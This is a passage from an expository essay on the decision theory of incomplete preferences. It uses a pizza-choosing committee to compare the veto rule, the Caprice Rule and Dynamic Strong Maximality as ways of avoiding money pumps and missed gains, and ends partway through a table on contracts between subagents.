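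Sorting the options into groups shows why the condition is sufficient for a finite set of options. Two options belong to the same group if a chain of weak preferences leads from each to the other. Suzumura consistency rules out strict preferences within a group. Preferences between groups can't form a cycle, because a cycle would have merged those groups into one. One can therefore rank the groups from worst to best and treat the options within each group as tied.

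A cyclic agent's preferences have no completion, but David and John's have three without ties. Every completion of the pair's preferences puts cheese at the bottom, sausage at the top and pepperoni above mushroom. Anchovy can go below mushroom, between mushroom and pepperoni, or above pepperoni. If nobody offers sausage, the best available pizza is anchovy in one of these three completions and pepperoni in the other two. Anchovy and pepperoni are also the only two pizzas the pair can end up with.

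Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality requires only this condition when preferences are incomplete, and not full transitivity. In Bradley's example, a teacher has only a range of possible scores for each student:

| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

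The teacher treats overlapping ranges as equal. Ann ranks above Bob because she is clearly better at maths and their English ranges overlap. Bob and Carol rank equally because each is clearly better at one subject. Ann and Carol are unranked because their ranges overlap in both subjects. Transitivity would require the teacher to rank Ann above Carol, but Bradley thinks the teacher may reasonably decline to.

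The example depends on treating Bob and Carol as equal. A committee with one member for each subject would instead have a preferential gap between them, since each member would veto one of the two students. The unanimity trader's preferences are always transitive, which is more than Bradley's condition requires.

### Losses that nobody can force

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of money pump. In a forcing money pump, the agent's preferences require it to make choices that lead to a sure loss. In a non-forcing one, its preferences permit those choices but also others.

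Petersen's Proposition 1 concerns agents that look only one step ahead and know what they will get from each choice. If their preferences are Suzumura consistent and they follow strong maximality, a rule Bradley proposed, no forcing money pump can exploit them. Under this rule, the agent first eliminates every option that is strictly worse than another available one. It then eliminates any option that ties with an eliminated one, repeats this until nothing more drops out, and chooses freely among the rest.

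When an agent compares only what it holds with one offer, its preferences force it to trade only if it strictly prefers the offer. Forcing it from A to A minus three cents would therefore take a series of offers, each strictly preferred to the one before. But the agent also strictly prefers A to A minus three cents, so its preferences would form a cycle, which Suzumura consistency rules out. With more options available, the series can also include ties, and Suzumura consistency rules out those cycles too.

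An agent that trades only by unanimity has this protection without anticipating later offers, whereas a cyclic agent needs foresight to escape even the standard pump. Suppose the cyclic agent from the start of the section knows that it will be offered the chance to trade A for B, then B for C, then C for A. If it reached the third offer with C, it would take A. The second offer is therefore a choice between keeping B and ending with A, so it keeps B, which it prefers to A. It pays one cent in total. But as Gustafsson notes in *Money-Pump Arguments*, other versions of the pump work even against agents that look ahead.

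Proposition 1 leaves open whether an agent might accept a loss its preferences merely permit, for instance by trading freely across its gaps. It also applies only if preferences stay fixed. The ticket buyer who paid $38 and sold for $30 after receiving news never had cyclic preferences.

### Gains around a loop

Path independence has two meanings here, and a comparison from physics helps to separate them. A reader of *Why Subagents?* worried that theorems about utility functions prove too much, because perhaps one can describe anything as having a utility function. Wentworth replied that ruling out cycles is a serious constraint, like requiring a vector field to be conservative.

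A vector field assigns an arrow to each point in space, such as the force on an electron at that point. Moving the electron takes energy where the force opposes the motion and releases energy where the force helps. In an electric field like the one in Wentworth's example, the net energy needed to move between two points is the same along every route, so it is zero for any loop. Fields with this property are called conservative. Most possible fields are not conservative, since the force could push the electron all the way round a loop.

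A conservative field has a potential, a single number at each point, and the energy needed to move between two points depends only on the difference between their potentials. Wentworth compares the potential to a utility function. An agent with cyclic preferences is like a field that pushes around a loop, because the agent sees every step as a gain even though it ends where it began.

This kind of path independence means that the change in value between two given points is the same by every route, but it does not determine where a route will end. On a hillside with two valleys, the difference in height between any two places does not depend on the path taken, but a ball released at the top may come to rest in either valley. Similarly, going from cheese to pepperoni raises David's utility by two, whether the pair trades directly or goes through mushroom, but the pair may still end with anchovy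 instead of pepperoni.

The comparison fits a single utility function better than a committee, because a committee's willingness to pay does not generally add up to zero around a loop. Suppose David and John share a purse, and each values a dollar in it at one unit of utility. The most they will pay for a trade is then the smaller of their two gains. If the smaller gain is negative, they need at least that much compensation to accept the trade.

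| Trade | David's gain | John's gain | Most the pair will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom to pepperoni | 1 | 1 | $1 |
| Pepperoni to anchovy | 1 | −2 | −$2 |
| Anchovy to mushroom | −2 | 1 | −$2 |
| Whole loop | 0 | 0 | −$3 |

Each diner's gains around this loop add up to zero, as in a conservative field. The pair's payments add up to −$3, so an outsider who led them around it would lose at least $3.

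The total cannot be positive for a unanimity trader whose subagents value money in this way, because the smallest gain at each step is no larger than the first subagent's gain, and the first subagent's gains sum to zero around the loop. An agent with one utility function has a total of exactly zero. A cyclic agent that would pay up to 10 cents for each of three swaps has a total of 30 cents, which is the most an outsider can take from it in one trip around the loop.

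The gaps act like friction. Pushing a heavy box around a room and back to where it started takes work in either direction, and friction can hold the box still in many places.

### Choices that only look cyclic

An observer who treats every choice as a sign of preference may still wrongly think that a unanimity trader has cyclic preferences. Mandler (2005), in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, argues that a rational agent with incomplete preferences can make intransitive choices.

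In the introduction to *Economics without Preferences*, Mandler imagines an agent choosing among three bundles of goods. Bundle *z* contains slightly more of everything than *w*, and the agent can't rank either of them against *x*. The agent keeps whichever of *x* and *z* it already has when offered the other, so an observer might call it indifferent between them, and likewise between *x* and *w*. But the agent prefers *z* to *w*, so this apparent indifference is intransitive. The agent's actual preferences are transitive, since they contain only the preference for *z* over *w*.

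An observer who records only some of the starting points can even find a strict cycle. That is how David and John, when they secretly followed a fixed order, seemed to prefer mushroom to anchovy, anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. The first two choices were refusals to trade, and in each case the pair would have kept the other pizza if they had started with it.

Bossert and Suzumura avoid the mistake by recording what the agent had before each choice. They ask only whether some preference without ties makes every chosen option at least as good as the status quo. A choice to keep the status quo always passes this test, so only switches can be evidence of a cycle. They also prove that if any acyclic preference passes the test, a complete ranking does too.

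Bossert and Suzumura give an example that no acyclic preference fits. In terms of the cycle at the start of this section, the agent swaps A for B, B for C and C for A when only the two options in that swap are available, and keeps what it has in every other situation. The agent therefore never trades when all three options are available, so someone who tested it only on the full menu would miss the cycle. Their criterion is weak for agents that rarely trade, because an agent that refuses every trade is consistent with any ranking.

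Even without a status quo, one choice reveals little about an agent's preferences. Bradley points out that someone who takes a banana when an apple is available may have been equally free to take the apple. In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen applied this to an agent choosing among A, A+ (a slightly better version of A), and B, which it can't compare with either. If it picks B, we can't conclude that it prefers B to A+, since it might pick A+ next time. Wentworth, who had been thinking of preferences as revealed by behaviour, replied that these could differ from the preferences one puts into the model.

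*Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Cajueiro and Ribeiro, 2025) offers tests for when a researcher may see only some of the options that a person would be willing to choose.

Preferences that change from one moment to the next can also make choices look cyclic. Suppose a person's ranking, from best to worst, is C, B, A a third of the time, B, A, C a third of the time, and A, C, B the rest of the time. Over many choices, this person chooses B over A two-thirds of the time, and likewise C over B and A over C, although every ranking is transitive. *Transitivity of preferences* tested models with this structure and found that the data from many studies designed to produce intransitive choices were consistent with transitive preferences. Someone whose ranking changes between trades can still lose by paying for a series of trades that leads back to the option they started with.

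A related dispute in ethics concerns whether "better than" is transitive. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels argue that it isn't. Arguments for this view often use a long series of outcomes in which each seems better than the one before, yet the last seems worse than the first. Handfield, in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, suggests that some of these outcomes may instead be incommensurate, and that an agent facing such outcomes may rationally keep the status quo. If one step in the series is between incommensurate outcomes, the agent can refuse that step and never complete the cycle.

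### How filling gaps can create a real cycle

An agent with incomplete preferences can acquire a real cycle if it fills the gaps carelessly. Manzini and Mariotti describe someone who ranks options by fairness and uses efficiency only when fairness gives no ranking. Suppose *a* is fairer than *c*, and fairness does not rank *b* against either. If *c* is more efficient than *b*, and *b* is more efficient than *a*, this person prefers *a* to *c*, *c* to *b* and *b* to *a*.

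David and John could make the same mistake by agreeing to settle every disagreement in favour of the pizza with fewer calories. Suppose mushroom has the fewest and pepperoni the most. They would trade pepperoni for anchovy and anchovy for mushroom because of the calories, then mushroom for pepperoni because they both prefer pepperoni. These trades would repeat without end, whereas under the veto rule they would stop at either pepperoni or anchovy.

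Suzumura's theorem guarantees a better way to fill the gaps. The pair could put anchovy anywhere between cheese and sausage in a single ranking and follow that ranking for every trade. The calorie rule fails because it settles each pair of options separately, without ensuring that the results form a single ranking.

### Telling gaps, ties and cycles apart

Someone who controls the offers can distinguish the possibilities with a few tests. The first is to offer a swap and then, if the agent accepts, the reverse swap on the same terms. An agent that accepts both is indifferent. An agent that accepts one and refuses the other prefers what it kept. If it refuses to swap in either direction, it may have a tie or a gap, and the sweetening test separates the two:

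| Attitude to A and B | Gives up A for B plus a small bonus? | Gives up B for A plus a small bonus? |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers B | Yes | No |
| Indifferent | Yes | Yes |
| Preference gap | No | No |

The bonus must be too small to outweigh a real preference. Trading must also take negligible effort, because a person who is indifferent but dislikes the effort will behave as if there were a gap.

Neither test can detect a cycle, since each pair in a cycle looks like an ordinary preference. Detecting one requires offering the agent the whole circuit of trades, with a fee at each step. An agent with gaps, ties or a single ranking refuses at least one of the trades, while a short-sighted cyclic agent pays for all of them and will pay again on the next circuit.

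A cyclic agent that looks ahead, or notices when it is going in circles, might stop partway and pass this test. A tester can still catch it by offering each swap separately, first giving it A and offering only B, later giving it B and offering only C, and finally giving it C and offering only A. If the agent pays for all three swaps and its preferences haven't changed between them, those preferences are cyclic.

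The test needs a third option, the sweetened version, because a single choice cannot distinguish indifference from a preferential gap, as Mandler (2009) showed.

Mandler (2025), in *The Myth of the Indifference Curve*, defines two options as indifferent if exactly the same options are better than each of them and exactly the same are worse. Equivalently, swapping one for the other can never turn a harmless series of trades into one that takes the agent from a better option to a worse one. If such a harmful series is possible, a gap separates the two options.

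By this definition, David and John have a gap between pepperoni and anchovy, because mushroom is worse than pepperoni but not worse than anchovy. Swapping anchovy for mushroom is harmless by itself, but if they had first traded pepperoni for anchovy, the two trades together would leave them with a worse pizza than they started with. By contrast, if neither diner cares whether a pizza comes in six slices or eight, adding a swap between the two versions to any series of trades makes no difference.

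Whether two options count as indifferent can depend on which other options exist. If mushroom were not on the menu, sausage would be the only pizza better than either pepperoni or anchovy, and cheese the only one worse than either. Under Mandler's definition, the pair would then be indifferent between pepperoni and anchovy, even though David and John still disagree about them. They could swap one for the other without risk of ending up with something worse, at least until someone added another pizza or a few dollars to the offers.

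## Whether order dependence is irrational

Nobody can make money by taking a unanimity trader through a cycle of trades, but it is still open to two complaints. Its results look arbitrary, because agents with the same values and the same offers ought to end up with the same holdings. It can also turn down money it could have had for certain.

### When more than one result is acceptable

Suppose two copies of David and John's committee both start with cheese and both receive offers of mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy. One committee sees pepperoni first and keeps it, while the other sees anchovy first and keeps that. Nothing that David or John values explains the difference. If an agent's reasons should determine what it does, this is a defect, because the two committees had the same reasons and acted differently.

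But this standard is too strict even for an agent with a complete ranking. A shopper facing two identical cans of soup has no reason to take one rather than the other, and sensibly takes one anyway. Philosophers call this picking, as opposed to choosing for a reason. Two shoppers with the same tastes may pick different cans without either making a mistake.

The reply to the charge of arbitrariness is that preferences may permit several options without requiring any of them. David and John's preferences permit either pepperoni or anchovy but rule out cheese and mushroom, since both diners prefer pepperoni to both. Under the veto rule, the pair always ends at an undominated improvement, so the order of offers only determines which of the acceptable results they reach.

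*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, an onlooker can predict that it will end up there. That does not mean the mule preferred the hay all along, or that it was wrong to set off.

The soup can comparison fits a committee less well. Nobody minds which can the shopper takes, but John loses if the pair ends with anchovy instead of pepperoni, and he can reasonably complain that an accident decided against him. His complaint is about fairness, though, and he could equally make it after losing a coin toss.

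An accidental order of offers has different odds from a coin toss. A coin toss would give pepperoni and anchovy equal chances, but a random order favours pepperoni if mushroom is also on offer, even though the pair never ends up with mushroom. The odds also depend on whoever arranges the offers, who may have interests of their own.

David and John can toss a coin between pepperoni and anchovy only if both are available at once. If anchovy is offered first and the offer expires, they have to decide before they know whether pepperoni will ever be offered. Accepting the first improvement is then a reasonable way to avoid being stuck with cheese.

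Consistent with this reply, *Choices without preferences* divides the theory of rational choice into a part about what an agent prefers and a part about how it implements preferences that leave some choices open. The paper argues that conservative policies and "coherently arbitrary" ones can both implement such preferences well. If so, two agents with the same preferences can act differently without either being irrational. The arbitrary picks need to be coherent because a series of them can add up to a loss even when each is harmless by itself.

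### The missed dollar

Take the two-member pizza committee with a purse, in which each member values a dollar at 0.1. It holds a pepperoni pizza, which we can call A. Someone will offer to swap A for a mushroom pizza, B, and then to swap B for A plus a dollar. The members' utilities are:

| Option | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| A plus $1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

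The two swaps together would make both members better off by 0.1. But the pepperoni member vetoes the first swap because it would leave them one point worse off, so the committee keeps A and never gets the dollar.

An agent that traded freely across its gaps would do better here. Suppose it accepts every swap unless it prefers what it already has. It gives up A for B, because it has no preference between them, and then gives up B for A plus a dollar. The trouble comes when the last offer is A minus a dollar, since the agent has no preference between that and B either:

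| Offers, in order | Result under the veto rule | Result of trading freely across gaps |
|---|---|---|
| A for B, then B for A plus $1 | A | A plus $1 |
| A for B, then B for A minus $1 | A | A minus $1 |

The veto rule gives the worse result in the top row, and free trading gives the worse result in the bottom row.

The committee would miss the dollar whichever offer came first. If the two offers were reversed, it would have no mushroom pizza to trade when the bonus was available, and would again end with A. With offers of the form "whatever you hold for X", the order can change the result, but the committee never misses a gain like this, because it accepts A plus a dollar whenever it is offered. Order dependence and missed gains can therefore occur separately, so evidence of one is not evidence of the other.

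Whether missing the dollar is irrational depends on the standard. The committee never pays anything, so it has not fallen for a money pump. It also chooses something at least as good as the status quo, which meets Bossert and Suzumura's standard. Game theorists call this standard individual rationality.

Petersen uses a stricter standard, opportunism, which requires an agent never to accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. The committee fails it, and so does the agent that trades freely. The stricter standard seems right for an agent that knows both offers are coming, because keeping A when A plus a dollar is available leaves the agent a dollar worse off, just as handing over a dollar would.

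### Short-sightedness and the second veto

The size of the bonus makes no difference to a committee that considers only the current offer. The pepperoni member would veto the first swap even if the second one paid a hundred dollars. An equally short-sighted person with a complete ranking who preferred A to B would refuse that swap too. Handfield describes such people as local maximizers, who always take the best option available at the moment. They would never give up smoking, start exercising or study hard, because all of these require a sacrifice now for a benefit later.

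Foresight doesn't always solve the problem for a committee. Suppose both members know about both offers. Once the committee holds the mushroom pizza, the mushroom member has a utility of 1 and would veto a swap that reduced it to 0.1. The pepperoni member foresees this and so vetoes the first swap.

With a bonus of fifteen dollars, the mushroom member would go from 1 to 1.5 in the second swap and would accept it, so the pepperoni member could safely approve the first. For any bonus below ten dollars, the members need a way to approve both swaps as a package, so that neither can back out halfway. A single agent with a gap between A and B can follow the plan more easily, because no part of it gains a reason to block the plan once it has B.

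### The Caprice Rule

Wentworth and Lorell argued that incomplete preferences make agents follow dominated strategies. The philosopher Elliott Thornley had already rejected a broader claim, common in AI safety, that certain theorems prove an agent must act as if it maximizes expected utility or else follow dominated strategies. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley examined the theorems people cited and found that none proves this. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, assumes that the agent can rank every pair of options.

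Without such a theorem, the case against gaps has to rest on examples like the one in the second row of the table. Thornley argued that an agent can escape all such examples by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down, a policy now known as the Caprice Rule.

An agent that follows this rule may still trade A for B. If it can then swap B for A minus a dollar, it refuses, because it has already turned down A, which it prefers to A minus a dollar. Refusing leaves it no worse off by its own standards, since it never preferred A minus a dollar to B.

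Thornley showed that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down A in order to choose later between B and C. If it prefers A to B, the rule forbids B and leaves only C, which goes against the agent's preferences if it prefers B to C. But by transitivity, it would then also prefer A to C. An agent that could foresee this would have taken A at the start, because it prefers A to both later options.

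If the agent can always keep what it has, it doesn't even need foresight. Suppose it accepts every offer that it prefers to its current holding, unless the rule forbids it. Its holding is then never worse than anything it has turned down. To see why, imagine that it holds B and prefers a new offer C, but cannot accept C because it once turned down some X that it prefers to C. By transitivity, it also prefers X to B. But then it was already holding something worse than an option it had turned down, which the rule would have prevented.

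### Both results from every order

Suppose David and John drop the veto rule, follow the Caprice Rule as a pair, and treat a disagreement between them as a gap across which they may trade. If mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy are each offered once, all six orders then allow them to end with either pepperoni or anchovy, and none allows them to end with cheese or mushroom.

For example, if the order is anchovy, mushroom, pepperoni, they must keep anchovy under the veto rule. Under the Caprice Rule, they may keep it or swap it for mushroom and then for pepperoni. If the order is pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, they may keep pepperoni or swap it for anchovy. They cannot then swap anchovy for mushroom, because they have already turned down pepperoni, which they both prefer to mushroom.

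The same is true of any finite list of "whatever you hold for X" offers. The agent can take any undominated option when it comes and keep it to the end, whatever came before. It cannot end with a dominated option, because it would have turned down something better. The order no longer limits which undominated options the agent can end with, but the rule doesn't determine which one it should pick.

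For a committee, this freedom can leave a member worse off. If David and John start with pepperoni and swap it for anchovy, John's utility falls from 3 to 1. The Caprice Rule guarantees only that they have not turned down an option that is better for at least one of them and worse for neither. John has good reason to insist on the veto rule, which guarantees that no trade makes either diner worse off, whereas a single person who cannot decide between two pizzas may have no such reason.

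### Dynamic Strong Maximality

The Caprice Rule also doesn't solve the problem of the missed dollar. At the start the agent has turned nothing down, so the rule allows it to keep A. An agent that expects to keep B after getting it might see no objection to keeping A, even though it could have had A plus a dollar. To be sure of avoiding this mistake, the agent has to compare whole plans.

Petersen proposed a rule that does so, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. It builds on strong maximality, Richard Bradley's rule for eliminating dominated options and any that tie with them. Under Petersen's rule, an agent may follow a plan if it passes two tests:

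- The plan survives this elimination among all the plans still open to the agent.
- No other surviving plan was a better choice at an earlier point.

In the example with the bonus, the agent has three plans at the start: keep A, swap once and keep B, or swap twice and get A plus a dollar. The last plan is better than keeping A, so the agent has to make the first swap. It may then end with either B or A plus a dollar.

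If the second offer is A minus a dollar, swapping twice is worse than keeping A, so the agent eliminates that plan at the start. If it then swaps A for B, the first test no longer rules out A minus a dollar, because A is gone and the agent has no preference between the two remaining options. The second test does rule it out, because keeping B was acceptable at the start and swapping twice was not.

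| Offers, in order | Possible results under the Caprice Rule | Possible results under Dynamic Strong Maximality |
|---|---|---|
| A for B, then B for A plus $1 | A, B or A plus $1 | B or A plus $1 |
| A for B, then B for A minus $1 | A or B | A or B |

### Three ways of looking ahead

Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should plan, so Petersen considered three kinds of chooser. A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now and is free to reconsider at every step. A sophisticated chooser predicts what it will do at the last step, works backwards from there, and considers only plans it expects to carry out. A resolute chooser settles on a plan at the start and sticks to it, even if a later step goes against its preferences at that moment.

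Petersen proved that Dynamic Strong Maximality keeps naive choosers' judgements consistent over time if they know what will follow from each choice. A plan acceptable now will still be acceptable later, and the agent's earlier self would have approved of any plan acceptable later. Such an agent can reach all the undominated results and no others. Under uncertainty, the proof also requires that the chance of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

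Sophisticated choosers face an extra difficulty, because working backwards requires a definite prediction at each step, and an agent with a gap between options can't predict which it will pick. Petersen borrowed a solution from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz. The agent splits the problem into several versions, one for each option it might pick at the gap, solves each version, and then compares the solutions. This method can still lead to a dominated result under ordinary strong maximality, but not under Dynamic Strong Maximality, even when there is uncertainty. The proof also covers cases where the chance of an event depends on the agent's later plans, as when someone predicts what the agent will do and acts on the prediction.

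Resolute choosers never carry out a plan that was worse than another as judged at the start, so Petersen did not think their case needed a formal proof.

All these results assume that preferences stay the same. They show that an agent can have gaps in its preferences without accepting sure losses or missing sure gains. According to Petersen, Wentworth and Lorell's argument assumes that the agent looks only one step ahead and leaves its current position only for something it prefers. The veto rule works exactly this way, but agents with gaps don't have to follow it.

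### The remaining choice

In each row of the last table, Dynamic Strong Maximality allows two results. The agent has a preferential gap between them, so adding a small bonus to one would still not make the agent prefer it.

A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the rule makes the agent give up A just because a better version of A is available later, so the agent reliably moves from one side of a gap to the other, at least for a while. Petersen replied that the agent can still end up on either side, because both B and A plus a dollar are acceptable.

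The same commenter suggested using the starting point to decide between them. An agent that started with A would end with A plus a dollar, while one that started with B would keep B. A committee that voted on complete plans would do the same, because A plus a dollar is a Pareto improvement on A, but B is not. The committee would keep the protection of the veto and still get the dollar when it started with A.

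The starting point doesn't determine which pizza David and John end up with. Pepperoni and anchovy are both improvements on cheese, and neither is better than the other for both diners. If they know all the offers in advance and vote on plans, they can reach either result whatever order the offers come in. They need some other way to choose, such as a coin toss, a habit or a bargain.

### The holiday puzzle

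The rules that avoid losses all make an agent's present choice depend on its past. Some philosophers think this dependence is irrational, because the past should make no difference to what one should do now. The philosopher Brian Hedden introduced a puzzle that tests this idea.

Suppose you cannot decide between a safari and a scuba diving holiday, and adding fifty dollars to either one would not settle it. On Monday, you put fifty dollars in either the safari box or the scuba box, and on Tuesday, you choose a box to keep. If you put the money in the safari box, you have no preference on Tuesday between the safari with fifty dollars and the scuba holiday without it. But if you then take the scuba holiday, you end up without the fifty dollars you could have had with it by putting the money in the scuba box on Monday.

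Seamus Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, analyses the puzzle as a conflict between three plausible claims:

- Preferences can have gaps.
- An option is permissible if nothing available is better.
- Taking the box without the money is not permissible.

The conflict arises because people's reasons to object disappear between Monday and Tuesday. On Monday, every complete ranking consistent with your preferences ranks putting the money with the safari and then going diving below diving with fifty dollars. By Tuesday, that better option is gone, and the rankings that favour diving strongly enough now rank taking the scuba box first, even without the money.

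Hedden gives up the third claim and accepts that taking the box without the money can be rational. Others conclude that rational preferences have no gaps. Seamus Bradley keeps the gaps and gives up the second claim. In his view, an agent can choose by preference alone only when she ranks one option at least as high as all the others. Otherwise she needs a procedure for picking. This procedure can be more or less rational, unlike the shopper's way of picking a can. A good one fits the agent's earlier choices, so it favours the safari box on Tuesday.

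The philosopher Adam Elga objected to an older solution, in which you plan on Monday to take the safari box and then do so. If someone offered you a choice between a safari with fifty dollars and a scuba holiday, you could take either. Elga found it strange that merely having made a plan should change how you ought to choose between the same two options.

Seamus Bradley answers that history affects only picking and never overrides a preference, so an agent that honours an earlier choice gives up nothing it prefers. The commitment also needs no conscious plan. Someone who asserts a claim is committed to what follows from it, whether or not they have thought about it, and putting the money in the safari box creates a similar commitment. The solution can therefore cover later decisions that the agent did not expect. Bradley leaves open how strong the commitment is, and gives only an informal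 argument that it always prevents losses.

Another solution supposes that putting the money with the safari makes you prefer the safari. Seamus Bradley objects that this requires too large a change of mind. The solution also requires you to choose the best option according to some complete ranking, which rules out certain compromises. For example, two people who want different toppings might both rank a half-and-half pizza second. No other option is better for both, but choosing the top option in either person's ranking would rule that pizza out.

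The Caprice Rule gives the same answer as Seamus Bradley's procedure. By putting the money with the safari, you turned down the scuba holiday with fifty dollars, so the rule forbids you to take the scuba holiday without it. Someone who ignored the past and tossed a coin on Tuesday would lose fifty dollars half the time. This is a strong reply to the charge that it is irrational for history to affect the result, because an agent with gaps in its preferences sometimes has to take its history into account to avoid a loss.

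### When the agent cannot see ahead

Petersen's rule can secure the bonus only if the agent knows it is coming, and people and committees often don't know what the next offer will be. Thornley replies that if an agent then gets a dominated result, the fault may lie in its knowledge or reasoning and not in its preferences. Petersen adds that complete preferences would not help. Suppose an agent thinks that giving up A can lead only to B, keeps A, and then learns that giving it up could have led to A plus a dollar. Someone who considered A and B exactly equal could easily have made the same mistake.

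These replies defend gaps in preferences, but they don't settle which rule a committee should adopt when it cannot see ahead. Suppose that before the first swap, from pepperoni to mushroom, the mushroom member has promised to accept the bonus if it comes, and that otherwise the committee will keep the mushroom pizza. The pepperoni member has a utility of 1 now, and after the swap would have 1.1 with the bonus and 0 without it. A member who cares about average utility should approve the swap only if the chance of the bonus is at least 91%. The veto looks reasonable at any lower chance, even if the bonus would have come.

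Wentworth, who came to think that subagents do better with contracts than with gaps, argued in a discussion with Thornley that small decision trees implicitly rule out most trades permanently. He expected problems like those in Thornley's examples to matter much less in a world with many more opportunities to trade.

Petersen answered that the proofs apply to trees of any size or complexity, as long as the tree correctly represents the agent's situation and the agent uses the right rule. This answers the objection about size, but the agent also has to be able to use the tree, and thirty take-it-or-leave-it offers allow more than a billion sequences of answers. The Caprice Rule is much easier to follow, since the agent only needs to compare each new offer with the options it has already turned down.

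Wentworth's doubt also weakens the case against the veto rule. In a large market, someone else could swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, then swap that for a pepperoni pizza plus a dollar. They could keep fifty cents and offer the committee the pizza and the other fifty cents for its own pepperoni pizza. Both members would accept, and the committee would get half of the dollar without ever having to trade for mushroom. Missing the dollar is a more serious problem where few people trade and nobody offers such deals.

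### Keeping the status quo as a rule of thumb

Mandler's 2005 paper on intransitive choice concluded that keeping the status quo is rational in simple settings but not in complex ones. For example, if the pizza committee is offered only a swap of A for B, it loses nothing by refusing, because B is not better. But if refusing also rules out A plus a dollar, keeping A leaves the committee with a dominated result.

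This verdict is compatible with Mandler's later claim, in *The Rationality of Choice*, that keeping the status quo protects people from harm, if harm means ending up worse off than before. A committee that misses the dollar could have done better, but it is no worse off than before.

Handfield defends keeping the status quo as a rule of thumb that helps people avoid poor choices among goods they cannot compare. He compares it with the ideal of global maximization, in which an agent considers every outcome it could reach through a whole series of choices and aims for one that no other beats. He finds this ideal attractive, but notes that it requires a great deal of information about future choices. Real agents rarely have that much, so simpler and more short-sighted rules are still worth studying.

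Another reason to think that the heuristic guards against the more common danger is that other people have a motive to move an agent from A to B and back to A minus a dollar, since they gain the dollar. Anyone who moves it from A to B and back to A plus a dollar has to pay that dollar, and will do so only if they get something else out of the trades, such as the use of the pizza in between. An agent that knows nothing about future offers and doesn't trust the people making them therefore has some reason to refuse every swap across a gap. If it can remember what it has turned down, the Caprice Rule protects it equally well from ending with A minus a dollar, and lets it accept the bonus if one comes.

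## Contracts and side payments that remove the dependence

The veto rule lets each subagent refuse any loss, but a subagent may agree to one if it gets something in return, such as money now or a concession from another subagent later. Such deals make a unanimity trader act more like an agent with a complete ranking and can remove some or all of its order dependence.

### Settling up afterwards

Soares put the case for such deals to Wentworth with two offers to Alice and Bob's market:

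- Alice loses one pepper, and Bob gains two mushrooms.
- Alice gains three peppers, and Bob loses two mushrooms.

Under the veto rule, Alice blocks the first offer and Bob blocks the second. If they accepted both, Alice would have two more peppers and Bob would have what he started with. Alice could then give Bob a pepper, leaving each of them one pepper better off. Soares argued that capable traders who value peppers would find a way to do this.

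They don't even need to know that both offers are coming. Once they have finished trading with each other, a mushroom is worth the same number of peppers, *v*, to each of them. If the offers are small compared with what they own, the first is worth 2*v* − 1 peppers to the pair and the second is worth 3 − 2*v*. These add up to two, so at least one offer is worth taking whatever *v* is. If *v* is 1, both are worth taking. If *v* is 3, the pair should take only the first, and Bob can compensate Alice for her pepper with one of his two new mushrooms.

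Wentworth objected that the pair can't simply do whatever raises total utility, because utilities have no common unit. Soares agreed that the utility functions are not enough and said the traders also need some shared idea of a fair split.

Wentworth also pointed out that settling up requires a way to make payments outside the market price. Soares replied that an agreement in advance can sometimes replace the payment. Suppose Alice and Bob will receive one of two equally likely offers. In one, Alice gains a million dollars and Bob loses one dollar; in the other, the amounts are reversed. Even if they can't pay each other, they can agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, which gives each an expected gain of $499,999.50.

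Many real systems cannot make contracts or side payments. Wentworth's example was the pancreas and the thalamus, which both use the body's energy but will never make a side deal over it. Soares accepted that many existing systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding money pumps, but expected sufficiently capable traders to do both.

### Paying for a pizza

Suppose David and John each have their own money, and an extra dollar is always worth one unit of utility to each of them. They can now make any trade that raises the sum of their utilities, because the one who gains can compensate the one who loses. The sums give a complete ranking, with 0 for cheese, 3 for mushroom, 4 for anchovy, 5 for pepperoni and 8 for sausage.

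If mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy are each offered once, the pair now ends with pepperoni in all six orders. When anchovy comes first, John later pays David to accept the swap to pepperoni. John gains two units from the swap and David loses one, so any payment between $1 and $2 leaves both better off.

Their bank balances still depend on the order. Suppose they always split the difference, so the payment is $1.50. In the four orders that led to pepperoni under the veto rule, they both end with the money they started with. In one of these, for example, David pays John $1.50 for the swap from mushroom to anchovy, then gets it back for the swap to pepperoni. In the two orders that begin with anchovy, John ends $1.50 poorer and David $1.50 richer. Someone selling them pizzas wouldn't see this dependence, because with side payments the order no longer affects which pizza they choose.

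Even this requires that a dollar's value to each diner stay the same as his wealth changes. If David cared less about money as he got richer, a payment early in the evening could change how much he would pay for a topping later, and the pizza itself might again depend on the order of the trades.

### A contract signed before the offers

David and John can also trade concessions instead of money. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John agrees to stop vetoing the swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David agrees to stop vetoing the swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Either concession alone would lower the utility of the person making it by one unit whenever the swap took place. With both concessions, the pair can go from mushroom to anchovy to pepperoni, which leaves both better off.

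But the two swaps may not happen equally often. If chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni are much more common, David gives up a lot of anchovy and gets little in return. Wentworth and Lorell therefore make the concessions random. When David and John sign, a random draw determines whether each gives up the relevant veto, with probabilities chosen to keep the overall chance of ending with anchovy the same.

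We can work out these probabilities for the 125 equally likely sequences of three random offers:

| Final pizza | No contract | Only John gives up his veto | Both give up their vetoes | John always does, David with probability 7/9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Mushroom | 0.104 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Pepperoni | 0.232 | 0.224 | 0.296 | 0.280 |
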